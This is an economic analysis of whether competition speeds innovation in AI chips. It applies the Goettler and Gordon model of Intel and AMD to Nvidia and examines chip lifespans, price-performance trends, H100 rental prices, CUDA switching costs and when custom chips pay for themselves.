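*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) combines the opposing arguments in a model of industries with two firms each. When the firms are level, stronger competition lowers their profits, so each has more to gain by pulling ahead and innovates faster. When one firm is behind, stronger competition lowers the profit it would earn by catching up, so it tries less hard. Where competition is weak, level firms have little reason to pull ahead, so most industries stay level and more competition raises innovation. Where competition is already strong, most industries have a leader and a laggard, and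 more competition lowers innovation. Innovation therefore rises and then falls as competition increases, forming an upside-down U on a graph.

Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on 311 British firms from 1973 to 1994. They counted patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often, and measured competition by how low profit margins were. Innovation can change competition, so they checked the result using privatisations, the European single market and other policies that had changed competition for reasons unrelated to innovation. Their coefficients imply that innovation peaks when profits are about 5% of sales.

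Nvidia's operating profit is about two thirds of its sales, a margin too high for the British data to support a conclusion. Taken literally, the fitted curve would put Nvidia far on the side where more competition speeds up innovation, but extending the curve that far would also predict practically no patents at all. The model doesn't fit a company like Nvidia either, because the leading firm in the model never innovates. It has no reason to, since the laggard would automatically learn the leader's previous technology and stay just one step behind.

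### A model of Intel and AMD

PC processors are a closer precedent. *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?* (Goettler and Gordon, 2011) covers Intel and AMD from 1993 to 2004, when the two companies made 95% of the world's PC processors. The performance of Intel's best processor rose by an average of 10.2% a quarter, and AMD's by 11%. The gains were irregular, with none in more than a fifth of quarters and more than 20% in nearly a fifth.

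AMD was in the market throughout, so the data alone cannot show what Intel would have done without it. Goettler and Gordon therefore modeled how the companies and their customers make decisions, fitted the model to the data and then ran it without AMD.

In the model, processors improve by climbing a ladder on which each rung is 20% faster than the one below. Every quarter, each company decides how much to spend on research. Its chance of climbing a rung is

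chance = a × x / (1 + a × x)

where x is research spending in millions of dollars and a measures how productive the research is. The estimate of a for Intel is 0.001, so $1 billion a quarter gives a 50% chance and $2 billion gives 67%. A company that is behind can learn from the leader. If it is one rung behind, each dollar of its research is almost four times as productive.

In the model, each buyer owns one processor and decides every quarter whether to keep it or buy a new one. Buyers weigh extra speed against the price and the trouble of upgrading, and expect processors to get better and cheaper. The companies know that someone who buys now probably won't buy again soon. Real buyers upgraded about every 3.3 years, and 82% of PC purchases in 2004 were replacements.

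Goettler and Gordon chose values for the model's seven main unknowns so that its results came close to 15 facts about the real market, including average prices and research spending as a share of revenue. They then simulated 10,000 markets for 300 quarters under different assumptions. In one simulation, they replaced AMD with a second company as strong as Intel.

| | Intel and AMD | Two equal Intels | Intel alone |
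|---|---|---|---|
| Chance per quarter that the best processor climbs a rung | 59.9% | 50.1% | 62.4% |
| Average price | $194 | $147 | $297 |
| Total research spending per quarter | $830 million | $652 million | $1,672 million |
| Consumer surplus, compared with Intel alone | 4.2% higher | 5.4% higher | – |

Without AMD, Intel would have innovated 4.2% faster and charged about 50% more. Consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, would have been $12 billion a year lower. Intel alone would have spent twice as much on research as the two companies together, so the returns to research diminish quickly in the model.

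AMD had accused Intel of shutting it out of part of the market, so Goettler and Gordon also simulated partial exclusion. Innovation was fastest when AMD could not reach half of the buyers, and was 4.8% faster than with open competition. Consumer surplus was highest when AMD could not reach 40% of buyers, although the gain was small.

### Why Intel would innovate faster alone

Processors hardly wear out, so a monopolist competes mainly with the ones its customers already own. Once everybody has one, the monopolist must offer something better to sell more. It can also charge a high price for upgrades, so it keeps much of the value it creates. AMD's presence in the market gives Intel a second reason to innovate, but price competition reduces what Intel earns from each improvement.

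Arrow's argument therefore does not apply here. His monopolist keeps earning its old profit if it invents nothing. A monopolist that sells durable goods would lose most of its sales if it stopped innovating, so it has much less profit to lose by replacing its own product. Goettler and Gordon checked this by having the companies in their model set prices without considering that a sale today reduces demand later. Innovation was then slightly faster with both Intel and AMD in the market than with Intel alone.

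### How much difference 4.2% makes

Processors that improve 10% a quarter become 6.7 times as fast in five years. If the rate were 4.2% higher, or 10.42% a quarter, they would become 7.3 times as fast. That lead of about 8% is less than the normal improvement in a single quarter. Intel alone would also charge about 50% more, so buyers would get less speed per dollar for more than 20 years.

In the model, Intel alone would innovate 25% faster than if it competed with an equally strong rival, and its processors would be about 50% better after five years. They would also cost twice as much, so their speed per dollar would take eight or nine years to match that of the competing companies' processors. Buyers would still be better off overall with two equal companies, because the model gives more weight to benefits that arrive sooner.

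The 4.2% difference is well within the model's margin of error. With AMD present, the model predicts that Intel has a 59.7% chance of improving its chips by one step each quarter, while the real figure was 55.7%. That error is larger than the difference AMD's presence makes in the model. The safest conclusion is that AMD lowered prices a good deal and had little effect on the pace of innovation. The data end in 2004, before Intel stagnated.

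### When competition would speed up improvement

Goettler and Gordon found several conditions under which two equal companies would innovate faster than one. They studied only PC processors, so any conclusion about whether AI chips meet these conditions is an inference.

Rapid growth in the number of buyers can make a monopolist improve its chips more slowly than competing suppliers would. The monopolist can sell its existing chips to people who have none, while two rival suppliers would still have to compete for those buyers. In the PC model, new buyers equal to 2.6% of the market arrive each quarter, or about 11% a year. AI chips have spread much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Even if every new chip was 2.5 times as fast as the existing ones, the number of chips must have grown by at least 80%.

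Many of these chips go to existing customers such as OpenAI. But when a company is adding chips rather than replacing them, a new chip can be worth buying even if it is no better than the old ones. For Nvidia, selling to such a company is much like selling to a first-time buyer.

The share of sales that replaces old chips depends on how fast sales grow and how long chips last. If the number sold grows by a factor G each year and each chip lasts L years, the chips retired this year are those sold L years ago. Replacing each of them with one new chip takes up a share of this year's sales equal to

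1 / G^L

The total computing power of the chips sold has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If each year's chips are 40% faster than the previous year's, the number sold has grown about 1.8-fold a year.

| Yearly growth in chips sold | Chips last 2 years | 4 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 31% | 10% | 3% |
| 1.4-fold | 51% | 26% | 13% |
| 1.1-fold | 83% | 68% | 56% |

If AI chips last four years, only about a tenth of current sales would be replacements, compared with 82% of PC purchases in 2004. So Nvidia probably faces little pressure now to improve on the chips its customers already own. Competition from other designers therefore matters more to the pace of improvement than it did for PC processors, at least until sales growth slows. If growth slowed to 10% a year, replacements would rise to about two thirds of sales.

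### How long AI chips last

The lifespan of AI chips is disputed because it affects the reported profits of the companies that own them. Hyperscalers generally spread the cost of a chip over five or six years. Fortune (2025) reported that the investor Michael Burry had accused them of stretching this period and had estimated that they would understate their costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro replied that such fears were overstated. Blockworks' *The useful lives of machines* reports that Burry estimates a chip lasts two or three years. It also reports that Amazon shortened its estimate for some AI hardware from six years to five because technology was developing faster.

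Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts the useful life at one to three years. It argues partly that heavily used chips wear out in that time, but its only evidence for this is the assessment of one unnamed Google architect. Microsoft's experience suggests much longer lives. Ornn Compute's *On GPU Depreciation* reports that Microsoft's Azure cloud retired machines using three older Nvidia chip models seven to nine years after the chips' launch, and scheduled its V100 machines for retirement after about 7.5 years. Azure probably installed many of these machines well after launch, so individual chips may have served for less time.

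Chips remain useful for the largest training runs for only a few years. Epoch AI measured how long after a chip's release developers were still publishing models trained on it that ranked among the ten largest by training compute. For the V100 and four newer designs, the median was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Owners can then use the chips to run finished models.

Rental prices give some idea of what older chips are still worth. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* cites December 2025 rates of $2.10 an hour for an H100 and $1.35 for the older A100, and argues that these rates barely cover operating costs. The H100 had once rented for more than $8 an hour. But GPU rental prices then rose about 30% by May 2026, which would be surprising if three-year-old chips were nearly worthless. A working life of four to six years seems more plausible than two, and would mean that replacements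 are a small part of current sales.

A data centre short of electricity may replace working chips even while the market is growing. As Princeton CITP explains, each chip uses power that a newer one could turn into more computing. Nvidia then has to offer a chip good enough to justify scrapping the old one, as Intel did with PC owners. If power shortages become the main limit on new data centres, the chips already in use will put more pressure on Nvidia to improve its chips than the table suggests.

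If chips wore out within two years, buyers would have to replace them whether or not Nvidia had improved them. When Goettler and Gordon added wear to their model, innovation fell, and it fell faster with two companies than with one. So a shorter physical life would not strengthen the case that competition speeds up innovation, though it would increase what buyers lose to monopoly prices.

### The value of speed and the ease of copying

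Two equal companies also innovate faster than one when buyers value speed highly and care little about price. In the PC model, a buyer would pay about $51 more, roughly a quarter of the average price, for a processor that is 20% faster and stays in use for four years. Extra speed is probably worth more in an AI data centre. If chips make up half of the data centre's cost, a chip that is 20% faster but needs no more space or power also gets 20% more work out of the rest of the data centre, so the extra speed is worth about 40% of the chip's price.

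Nvidia's customers also seem less sensitive to price. In the model, a temporary 1% price increase would cost Intel about 2.2% of its sales. Nvidia can raise prices without selling fewer chips, but only while demand exceeds supply. Goettler and Gordon note that PC buyers' preferences were far from the range in which competition speeds up innovation, so AI buyers' preferences may be closer to that range but still outside it.

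The pace of innovation also depends on how easily companies can copy each other. Companies gain little from leading if copying is very easy, but if it is impossible, a company that falls far enough behind gives up and the leader faces less pressure to innovate. Between these extremes, two equal companies can innovate up to 11% faster than a monopolist, which would make chips nearly 30% better after five years. The best results come when copying is 30–40% as effective as in the PC market, where Intel and AMD licensed many of their technologies to each other. A company one step behind would then get 1.2 to 1.6 times as much from each research dollar as the leader, compared with nearly four times in the PC market.

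Nobody has made a similar estimate for AI chips. The designers share TSMC and a few memory suppliers, so some improvements reach all of them. Nvidia's software is much harder to share because it was written for Nvidia's chips. Copying may therefore be less effective than it was between Intel and AMD, but we can only guess whether it falls in the favourable range.

### Buyers that can design their own chips

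In the PC model, each buyer is too small to affect the market, and no new company can enter it. Nvidia, by contrast, depends on a few giant customers, some of which design their own chips. To keep selling to such customers, Nvidia has to offer something better than they could make themselves, even when they are adding chips rather than replacing old ones.

This pressure resembles the threat from new technology that Schumpeter described, and it may partly make up for the weak pressure from the installed base. Smaller customers benefit too, because they can buy the same improved chips, though perhaps at higher prices than a hyperscaler can negotiate. But large buyers could also weaken Nvidia's incentive to innovate, because Nvidia earns less from developing a better chip if they can bargain away most of its extra value.

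Nvidia replaces its own products quickly. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* reports that the Blackwell generation largely displaced the H100 and H200 in Nvidia's sales during 2025, and that one new chip, the B300, came to provide most of the computing power it sold. Competition from chips that customers design themselves could explain this, but so could the shortage of memory and packaging. The PC model assumes that companies can make as many chips as they can sell. If Nvidia can get packaging for only 10 million chips, it can increase its chip revenue only by making each one worth more. Nvidia would have this reason to innovate even without rivals, but the reason will weaken as factories catch up with demand.

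## How AI chip prices and performance have moved since 2020

The computing performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has grown about 49% a year since 2023 (90% confidence interval 36–66%), doubling every 1.7 years, according to Epoch AI. For each quarter, Epoch AI divides the total peak speed of the chips sold, across 24 models, by what buyers spent on them in constant 2025 dollars. The confidence interval reflects only scatter around the trend, not errors in the prices, and Epoch AI uses a single estimated price for most chips over the whole period.

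AI chips' performance per dollar grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000 and offered only 27% more performance per dollar than the older A100. Its price then fell slowly, to about $26,000 in 2025. Since the price of any one chip changes little, most of the gains come when Nvidia releases a new generation, and they depend on what Nvidia charges for it.

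From the first quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold for all chips and 2.8-fold for Nvidia's A100, H100, H200 and Blackwell chips alone, so cheap custom chips do not explain the increase.

Energy efficiency has improved at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) finds that leading chips' operations per second per watt double about every two years. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that the efficiency of chips used in machine learning doubled every three years, or grew 26% a year. In 2024 the most efficient chip in 16-bit arithmetic was Meta's custom MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion operations per second per watt, compared with 1.4 trillion for the H100. These figures cover only the chips, and a whole data centre draws roughly twice as much power, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*.

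### Four generations of Nvidia chips

The table compares Nvidia's main chips at 8-bit precision. The prices are Epoch AI's estimates, while the memory figures and the Rubin row come from Nvidia's specifications and press reports.

| Chip | First sold | Price | 8-bit speed (H100 = 1) | Memory | Memory speed (per second) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | $12,000 | 0.32 | 80 GB | 2 TB | 400 W |
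| H100 | 2022 | $25,000 | 1.00 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB | 700 W |
| B200 | Late 2024 | $37,000 | 2.53 | about 190 GB | 8 TB | 1,000–1,200 W |
| Rubin | 2026 | not published | about 9 | 288 GB | 22 TB | 1,800 W or more |

From the A100 to the B200, 8-bit speed rose eightfold, but the price tripled and power use rose almost as much. Speed per dollar and speed per watt therefore each improved about 2.6-fold in four and a half years, or about 24% a year, which is half the 49% trend.

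Part of the difference comes from lower-precision arithmetic. A 4-bit number takes half the space of an 8-bit number, and a chip can process about twice as many per second, at some risk to accuracy. To calculate its trend, Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the number of bits, so halving the precision counts as an improvement only if speed more than doubles. The B300, an upgraded Blackwell chip, is no faster than the B200 at 8 bits but 1.5 times as fast at 4 bits. The trend includes that gain, although it helps only developers who can use 4-bit arithmetic. Using the B300's 8-bit speed instead would lower annual growth between the first and last quarters from 40% to about 30%.

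Better hardware design accounts for much of the rest. Speed in 16-bit arithmetic alone has risen 36% a year, according to Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*.

Chips have also become larger. The H100 has one processor die and the B200 has two, so speed per die rose only 1.3-fold. This matters little to buyers, who care about speed per dollar and per watt.

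Comparisons of whole racks show the largest gains. SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia resets the economics of AI factories, again* (2026) describes Rubin as about five times as fast as Blackwell per chip and ten times per system. It calls these gains annual, but Rubin reached customers nearly two years after the first Blackwell chips. The fivefold figure is for 4-bit arithmetic, and the gain at 8 bits is about 3.5-fold. The tenfold figure comes from an Nvidia comparison of interactive use, where Blackwell's output drops sharply. A company that runs AI agents can see such gains, but they combine improvements in the chip, its memory, the network and the software.

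### Why peak speed can mislead

A chip reaches its peak speed only if data arrives fast enough. To write each word or part of a word, a language model has to read nearly all of its parameters, the numbers it learned in training. For a model with 70 billion parameters stored in 8 bits each, that is 70 GB. An H100 takes about 21 milliseconds to read this much from memory but needs only 0.07 milliseconds for the arithmetic. If it served one user at a time, its processor would be idle more than 99% of the time.

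Operators therefore serve many users at once, so that one reading of the parameters produces output for all of them. But the chip must also store intermediate results for each conversation, and these fill its memory. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, AI agents add to this problem because they work with very long texts, and operators have to move the stored results between machines or into slower memory.

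Memory speed rose fourfold from the A100 to the B200, half as much as 8-bit processing speed. Peak processing speed therefore overstates the improvement for work limited by memory speed. Large models also run on many chips that constantly exchange results, so a slow network leaves processors idle. Nvidia's links between H100s carry seven times as much data as the standard connection, PCI Express 5.0, according to Epoch AI.

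Peak speed can also understate progress. Li found that the world's capacity to run agents recently grew faster than its 8-bit compute, because memory and networks improved too. Artificial Analysis avoids this problem by replaying real coding sessions and counting how many agents a system can serve per megawatt at an acceptable speed.

### What it costs to rent an H100

Rental prices change faster than purchase prices and reflect the current value of computing time. The contract prices below are the middle half of the range in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The index combines rental prices from across the cloud market.

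| Period | One-year contract, per hour | Index, per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $2.65–3.30 | $6.62 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $2.20–2.50 | $4.77 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $3.60 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $2.84 |
| March 2026 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.80 |

During the 2023 shortage, customers without a long contract paid far more to rent chips than those with one. Rents then fell for two years. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that cloud companies had spare chips and competed on price to keep them in use. Most observers expected rents to keep falling as Blackwell arrived. Instead, demand for AI agents and image and video generation used up the spare capacity, and the price of one-year contracts rose from $1.70 to $2.35 in five months. Higher server prices also led some operators to postpone new data centres.

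The index stayed at about $2.80 throughout this rise. Cloud companies seldom change their posted hourly rates, so a shortage appears first as a lack of available chips. By February 2026 H100s for hourly rental had sold out.

Purchase prices don't show these swings either. From 2023 to October 2025, the price of a new H100 fell about 13%, while the rent on a one-year contract fell by more than 40%. Competition between cloud companies therefore made compute cheaper for renters even though Nvidia hardly cut its price. When rents rose again, the extra income from chips already installed went to their owners, not to Nvidia. A chip rented all year at $2.35 an hour brings in about $20,600 before electricity and other costs, or 82% of its $25,000 purchase price.

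Newer chips offer renters more for their money. In the spring of 2026, the B200 rental index was $3.68 an hour and the H100 index was $2.82, so renters paid 30% more for 2.5 times the peak 8-bit speed. The gap between the rent and speed increases may be this large partly because peak speed overstates the B200's advantage, and partly because posted B200 rates were too low to balance supply and demand. SemiAnalysis reports that some customers were paying Amazon $14 an hour for a B200.

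In mid-October 2026, H100 transactions averaged $2.74 an hour on one index, while the median advertised rate was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Supply then suddenly exceeded demand, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. Parekh writes that SpaceX cut its Blackwell rent from $15.50 to about $11 after Anthropic returned chips, and partly attributes the new supply to curbs on Chinese companies' use of Nvidia chips abroad. If the excess lasts, it will undermine the view that scarcity explains Nvidia's margin and show whether Nvidia cuts prices when chips are no longer scarce.

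### Nvidia's release schedule and research

Nvidia has sped up its product releases, whereas a complacent monopolist would be expected to slow down. DIGITIMES reports that Nvidia aims to release a new architecture every year instead of every two years. In practice, Rubin followed Blackwell by almost two years, and the B300 came out between them. The B300 was a smaller step, with more memory and faster 4-bit arithmetic, but Epoch AI estimates that buyers spent $32 billion on it in the last quarter of 2025, twice as much as on the original Blackwell chips.

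Nvidia's research spending also grew, from $7.3 billion in the financial year ending in January 2023 to $12.9 billion two years later, according to its annual reports. Revenue grew much faster, so research fell from 27% of revenue to 10%. The falling share is weak evidence of complacency, because designing a chip costs the same however many Nvidia sells. But the higher spending is not strong evidence of competition either, because a monopolist with five times the sales would also gain more from each improvement and so have reason to spend more on research.

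### The Blackwell fault of 2024

Releasing complex chips quickly carries risks. heise online's *Blackwell* recounts press reports from early August 2024 that a design error could delay Nvidia's Blackwell chips by months. Blackwell worked, but too many of the chips came out of the factory defective. Capacity Media's *Blackwell GPU flaw '100% Nvidia's fault,' says CEO Jensen Huang* reports that TSMC found the flaw late in the production process. Huang said Nvidia had designed seven chips from scratch and had to start producing them all at the same time.

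Nvidia fixed the problem by changing the mask, the pattern the factory prints onto the silicon. It then planned to begin large-scale production in the last quarter of 2024. According to TechPowerUp, it also used some of the low-yielding output to meet demand, which reduced its gross margin.

According to Club386's *Nvidia fixes design flaws plaguing Blackwell AI chips*, the delay may have affected Meta, Microsoft and Google's parent company Alphabet at once. They could still buy H100s, but these gave only about half as much performance per dollar as Blackwell chips. Buyers spent $19.6 billion on H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2024. Had they spent it all on Blackwell chips, they would have received about 620,000 more H100-equivalents, roughly a tenth of the world's total at the time, or about a month's growth. Each quarter of delay therefore reduced the computing power buyers received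 by at most that much, and probably less, because factories could not have switched all production to Blackwell at once.

If the market had been split among several suppliers of similar size, a design fault at one would have affected less of it. Google began using its TPU v6e in the third quarter of 2024, while Nvidia was still preparing to ship Blackwell. However, having more chip designers would not protect buyers from a fault at TSMC, because nearly all designers depend on it.

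### Whether competition made a difference

Chips have improved rapidly, but they might have improved faster in a competitive market. If competition had raised growth in performance per dollar from 49% to 60% a year, chips would offer 43% more performance per dollar after five years, so the lack of competition would be a large loss to buyers. But 60% lies within the confidence interval of the 49% estimate, so the data could not reliably detect such a difference even if a competitive market existed for comparison.

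Earlier years are not a good comparison either, because Nvidia already led the market for machine-learning GPUs. Epoch AI previously found that GPU performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for GPUs used in machine learning. These rates, 33% and 40% a year, are a little below the recent trend, but they are based on a different kind of arithmetic.

Performance per dollar hardly improved until mid-2024, while Nvidia had few rivals, then improved quickly once AMD and Google were selling or using far more chips. This timing suggests that competition contributed, but the success of the MI300X, AMD's main AI chip at the time, could have influenced the price of Nvidia's Blackwell chips but hardly their design. Chip design takes years, and Nvidia announced Blackwell in March 2024, within months of the MI300X's launch.

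AMD's early sales put little visible pressure on prices. Epoch AI estimates that an MI300X cost $12,500 and had 1.3 times the 8-bit speed of an H100, so its price per unit of speed was about a third of the H100's. Even so, Nvidia sold more than eight H100s or H200s for every MI300X in the third quarter of 2024. Most buyers evidently didn't regard the two as close substitutes.

Google's cost of computing power fell faster than Nvidia's prices over the same period. Computing power equivalent to one H100 cost Google about $14,000 with the TPU v5e, its main chip in 2023, and $5,000 with the TPU v7 in 2025. That is a 2.8-fold improvement, compared with a twofold improvement for Nvidia's buyers between the H100 at its 2023 price and the B200. The technology therefore probably allowed faster improvement than Nvidia delivered. But Google started from a much smaller chip, and its figures are costs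 rather than selling prices.

From the H100 to the Blackwell-generation B200, the estimated production cost per H100-equivalent of compute fell by about a quarter, from $3,300 to $2,500, while the price per H100-equivalent fell by more than 40%, from $25,000 to $14,600. Most of the saving to buyers therefore came from a smaller markup on each unit of compute. Competition from AMD and custom chips could have reduced the markup, but so could Nvidia's need to make Blackwell attractive to customers who already owned H100s, which a monopolist would also face.

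## What keeps buyers with Nvidia and what lets rivals in

In late 2024, AMD's MI300X offered peak computing speed at about a third of the H100's price, yet Nvidia far outsold it. Buyers stay with a more expensive supplier if switching would cost them more than they would save. Most of the cost of leaving Nvidia comes from software, but the links between chips also matter, as does Nvidia's control over deliveries.

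### Software written for CUDA

CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. Air Street Press' *Chips all the way down* recounts that Nvidia released it in 2007, gave it away and made it work only on its own chips. CUDA brought in little revenue for more than a decade. But in 2012 researchers used two Nvidia gaming GPUs to train AlexNet, an image-recognition model that beat its nearest competitor by 11 percentage points, and Nvidia's GPUs became the usual choice for AI. The developers of the main AI software libraries then put the most work into supporting CUDA because most of their users had Nvidia chips, and new users bought Nvidia chips because the libraries ran best on them.

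Nvidia supplies ready-made code, debugging tools and software that lets thousands of chips train one model together. Customers have written millions of lines of their own code on top of these tools, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it*. Even if a competitor matched Nvidia's tools, customers would still have to move their own code. Amazon's internal documents once described CUDA as a major roadblock to the adoption of Amazon's chips.

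Moving a program from Nvidia's chips to AMD's starts with translating its CUDA code, which AMD has partly automated. In one test on a signal-processing program, AMD found that its tool preserved up to 81% of the code, leaving engineers to deal with the rest.

Translated code may work but run slowly. Nvidia's chips carry out instructions in groups of 32 threads, or parallel strands of calculation, while AMD's use groups of 64, so code designed around 32 can leave part of an AMD chip idle. Engineers then have to retune the kernels, the small programs that do the heavy arithmetic. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta did this when it began training its recommendation models, which predict what users will click on, on AMD's MI350X as well as Nvidia's B200. Meta's changes made training up to 1.5 times as fast as with directly translated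 code. Without them, AMD's chips would have run up to a third slower, more than cancelling out a price advantage of about a quarter.

Programmers also have to test the new code, because a kernel can run fast and still give wrong results. They may have to repeat this work with each generation of chips. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) reports that AMD's new MI455X has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X, so programmers have to test their code on both. Nvidia's Rubin, by contrast, uses instructions very similar to Blackwell's.

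Engineers' habits also make it harder to switch from Nvidia. According to Hazy Research's *AMD GPUs go brrr* (2025), a Stanford group's account of programming AMD chips, some memory instructions on those chips behave in odd ways that AMD has not documented. Most modern kernels also rely on features that only Nvidia's chips have. An engineer who has spent years with CUDA would have much to relearn on AMD chips and would probably work more slowly at first.

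Many customers never deal with CUDA directly. 快科技's *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉！AMD放言：CUDA已不值一提* (2026), a Chinese news report, quotes the AMD executive Andrew Dieckman as saying that customers hardly mention CUDA any more, because they use higher-level tools that handle the hardware for them. AMD has a commercial interest in saying this, and the claim is less true of the largest buyers. Meta, for example, has many custom kernels, each written for a single model.

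### Chip links and whole racks

Nvidia also has faster links between chips. A B200 can send 900 gigabytes per second to the other chips in its group, compared with 538 for AMD's MI350X. Nvidia connects its chips through switches, so any chip can reach any other, while the MI350X has only direct links between individual chips. Since each brand has its own links, a buyer can't add a few AMD chips to an Nvidia system and has to set up a separate system for them.

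Nvidia now sells whole racks in which 72 GPUs work as one system. To compete for customers who buy by the rack, a rival needs a good chip and must also match Nvidia's switches, wiring and assembly. AMD's competing rack, Helios, also holds 72 chips. On paper, its MI455X chip has 14% more peak 8-bit speed and 50% more memory than Nvidia's Rubin. But Shan and colleagues report that AMD has no suitable switch of its own and relies on Broadcom for one. Signals also weaken between AMD's chips and the switches, so up to 85% of these links need extra components to restore the signal, more than 550 per rack. These components add cost, use power and complicate assembly, and AMD has had trouble increasing production.

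### Who gets chips first

In a shortage, Nvidia decides whose orders to fill first, and a customer may worry that buying from a competitor will move it down the queue. Suppose a cloud company that wants 100,000 B200s considers replacing 10,000 of them with AMD's MI355X. At the prices given earlier, it would save $9,500 a chip, or $95 million. If Nvidia then delivered the other 90,000 chips three months late, the company would lose about $725 million in rent at the spring 2026 rate of $3.68 an hour. A one-in-seven chance of such a delay would be enough to cancel the saving.

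The real loss would be smaller, because the company would save on electricity and could retire the chips later. But fear of a delay can keep customers loyal whether or not Nvidia would ever cause one.

Nvidia can also reward customers for staying. Parekh recalls that after OpenAI began renting Google's TPUs in 2025, Nvidia made a new deal with OpenAI, which said it had no current plans to use TPUs. OpenAI changed its mind in October 2026.

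But a shortage of Nvidia chips also pushes buyers towards competitors. Meta and Anthropic buy from several suppliers to avoid bottlenecks, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

### When a custom chip pays for itself

A large buyer can avoid Nvidia's margin by designing its own chip, but it has to pay for the design however few chips it makes. If the design costs F, Nvidia's price for a unit of compute is p and the custom chip supplies the same unit for k, the buyer breaks even at

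N = F / (p − k)

units.

Companies rarely publish chip design costs. Air Street Press reports that Nvidia invested $3 billion in developing the P100, the AI chip it released in 2016. A company that designs a simpler chip and hires Broadcom to do part of the work may spend much less. The Next Web's *Anthropic confirmed it is designing custom chips for Claude* reports that Anthropic is offering chip engineers $320,000 to $485,000 a year. At $400,000 a year each, 500 engineers would cost $400 million over two years. Including test chips and design software, $500 million is a reasonable low estimate.

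The table assumes that a custom chip costs $5,000 per H100-equivalent, about what Google seems to pay for its TPU v7.

| Design cost | Alternative | Alternative's price per H100-equivalent | Saving | H100-equivalents to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 billion | Nvidia B200 | $14,600 | $9,600 | 313,000 |
| $3 billion | AMD MI355X | $10,800 | $5,800 | 517,000 |
| $3 billion | B200 at half price | $7,300 | $2,300 | 1.3 million |
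| $500 million | Nvidia B200 | $14,600 | $9,600 | 52,000 |

In the first row, the buyer would otherwise have spent about $4.6 billion on B200s, and even in the last, about $760 million. A company with $100 million to spend on chips would save only $66 million with a custom design. It would also have to reach the break-even number before the design became outdated, perhaps within two or three years. A small buyer would probably pay more per chip than Google does, and it would also need to write software for the new chip.

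Google and Amazon easily pass the $3 billion threshold, as does OpenAI, which added about 1.6 million H100-equivalents in two years. Most countries don't pass it. At the end of 2025, all countries other than the United States and China together had less than a fifth of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Even if these had been divided so that as many countries as possible had 313,000 each, no more than a dozen countries could have had that many.

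AI may lower these thresholds by making chips cheaper to design. OpenAI and Broadcom took only nine months to design Jalapeño, a chip for running finished models, because they automated some tasks with AI, according to SiliconANGLE.

The same formula shows how far the threat of custom chips could push down Nvidia's prices. A buyer gains from its own chip as long as Nvidia charges more than

k + F / N

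With a design cost of $3 billion, a customer that needs 1 million H100-equivalents would switch to its own chip if Nvidia charged more than $8,000 per unit. Nvidia could keep that customer by charging slightly less, and would still earn a margin of about 69% over the B200's estimated production cost of $2,500 per H100-equivalent. For a customer that needs 5 million, Nvidia would have to lower its price to $5,600, a margin of 55%. Custom chips can therefore cut Nvidia's margin on its largest customers, but they don't bring prices close to cost. A customer that needs only 10,000 units can't credibly threaten to switch, because its own chip would save money only if Nvidia charged more than $305,000 per unit.

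### How far Nvidia's competitors have come

Google has gone furthest in replacing Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents of computing power at the end of 2025, of which almost 4 million were TPUs. That puts the TPU share between 75% and 80%, although uncertainty in the TPU estimate alone widens the range to between 62% and 90%. Most of the computing power that the other four hyperscalers owned came from Nvidia chips.

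Google long kept its TPUs in its own data centres and rented some of them out. *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Google was beginning to sell them to other companies, though it still kept most for itself. Some now run at Meta, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*, and Oracle plans to rent out TPUs from 2027. Morgan Stanley forecasts that Google will earn $84 billion from direct TPU sales in 2027, according to a Korean news report, *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026). That figure, which excludes the TPUs that Google uses or rents out, is about 12% of the revenue Nvidia expects in roughly the same period.

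Duprey (2026) describes a forecast that the number of Google's TPUs could triple to 8.8 million by 2027. If this takes one year, Google's volume will grow only slightly faster than the market, which has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. If it takes two years, the number of chips will grow more slowly than that, and Google will need much faster chips to keep its share.

Anthropic is the largest known outside customer for Google's TPUs. Parekh counts about $400 billion of Google-linked commitments in Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing, about half of what the company plans to spend on compute. Only $161 billion of this is definitely for TPU systems, which Anthropic will lease through Broadcom over five years. Another $115 billion will go to Google's cloud service, for TPUs and possibly other things, and the rest is an estimate of what Anthropic might spend between 2028 and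 2031. OpenAI has not disclosed how many TPUs it will buy. Nvidia's chief executive says OpenAI had earlier committed to spending about $600 billion on Nvidia servers by 2030, so it will probably remain one of Nvidia's main customers.

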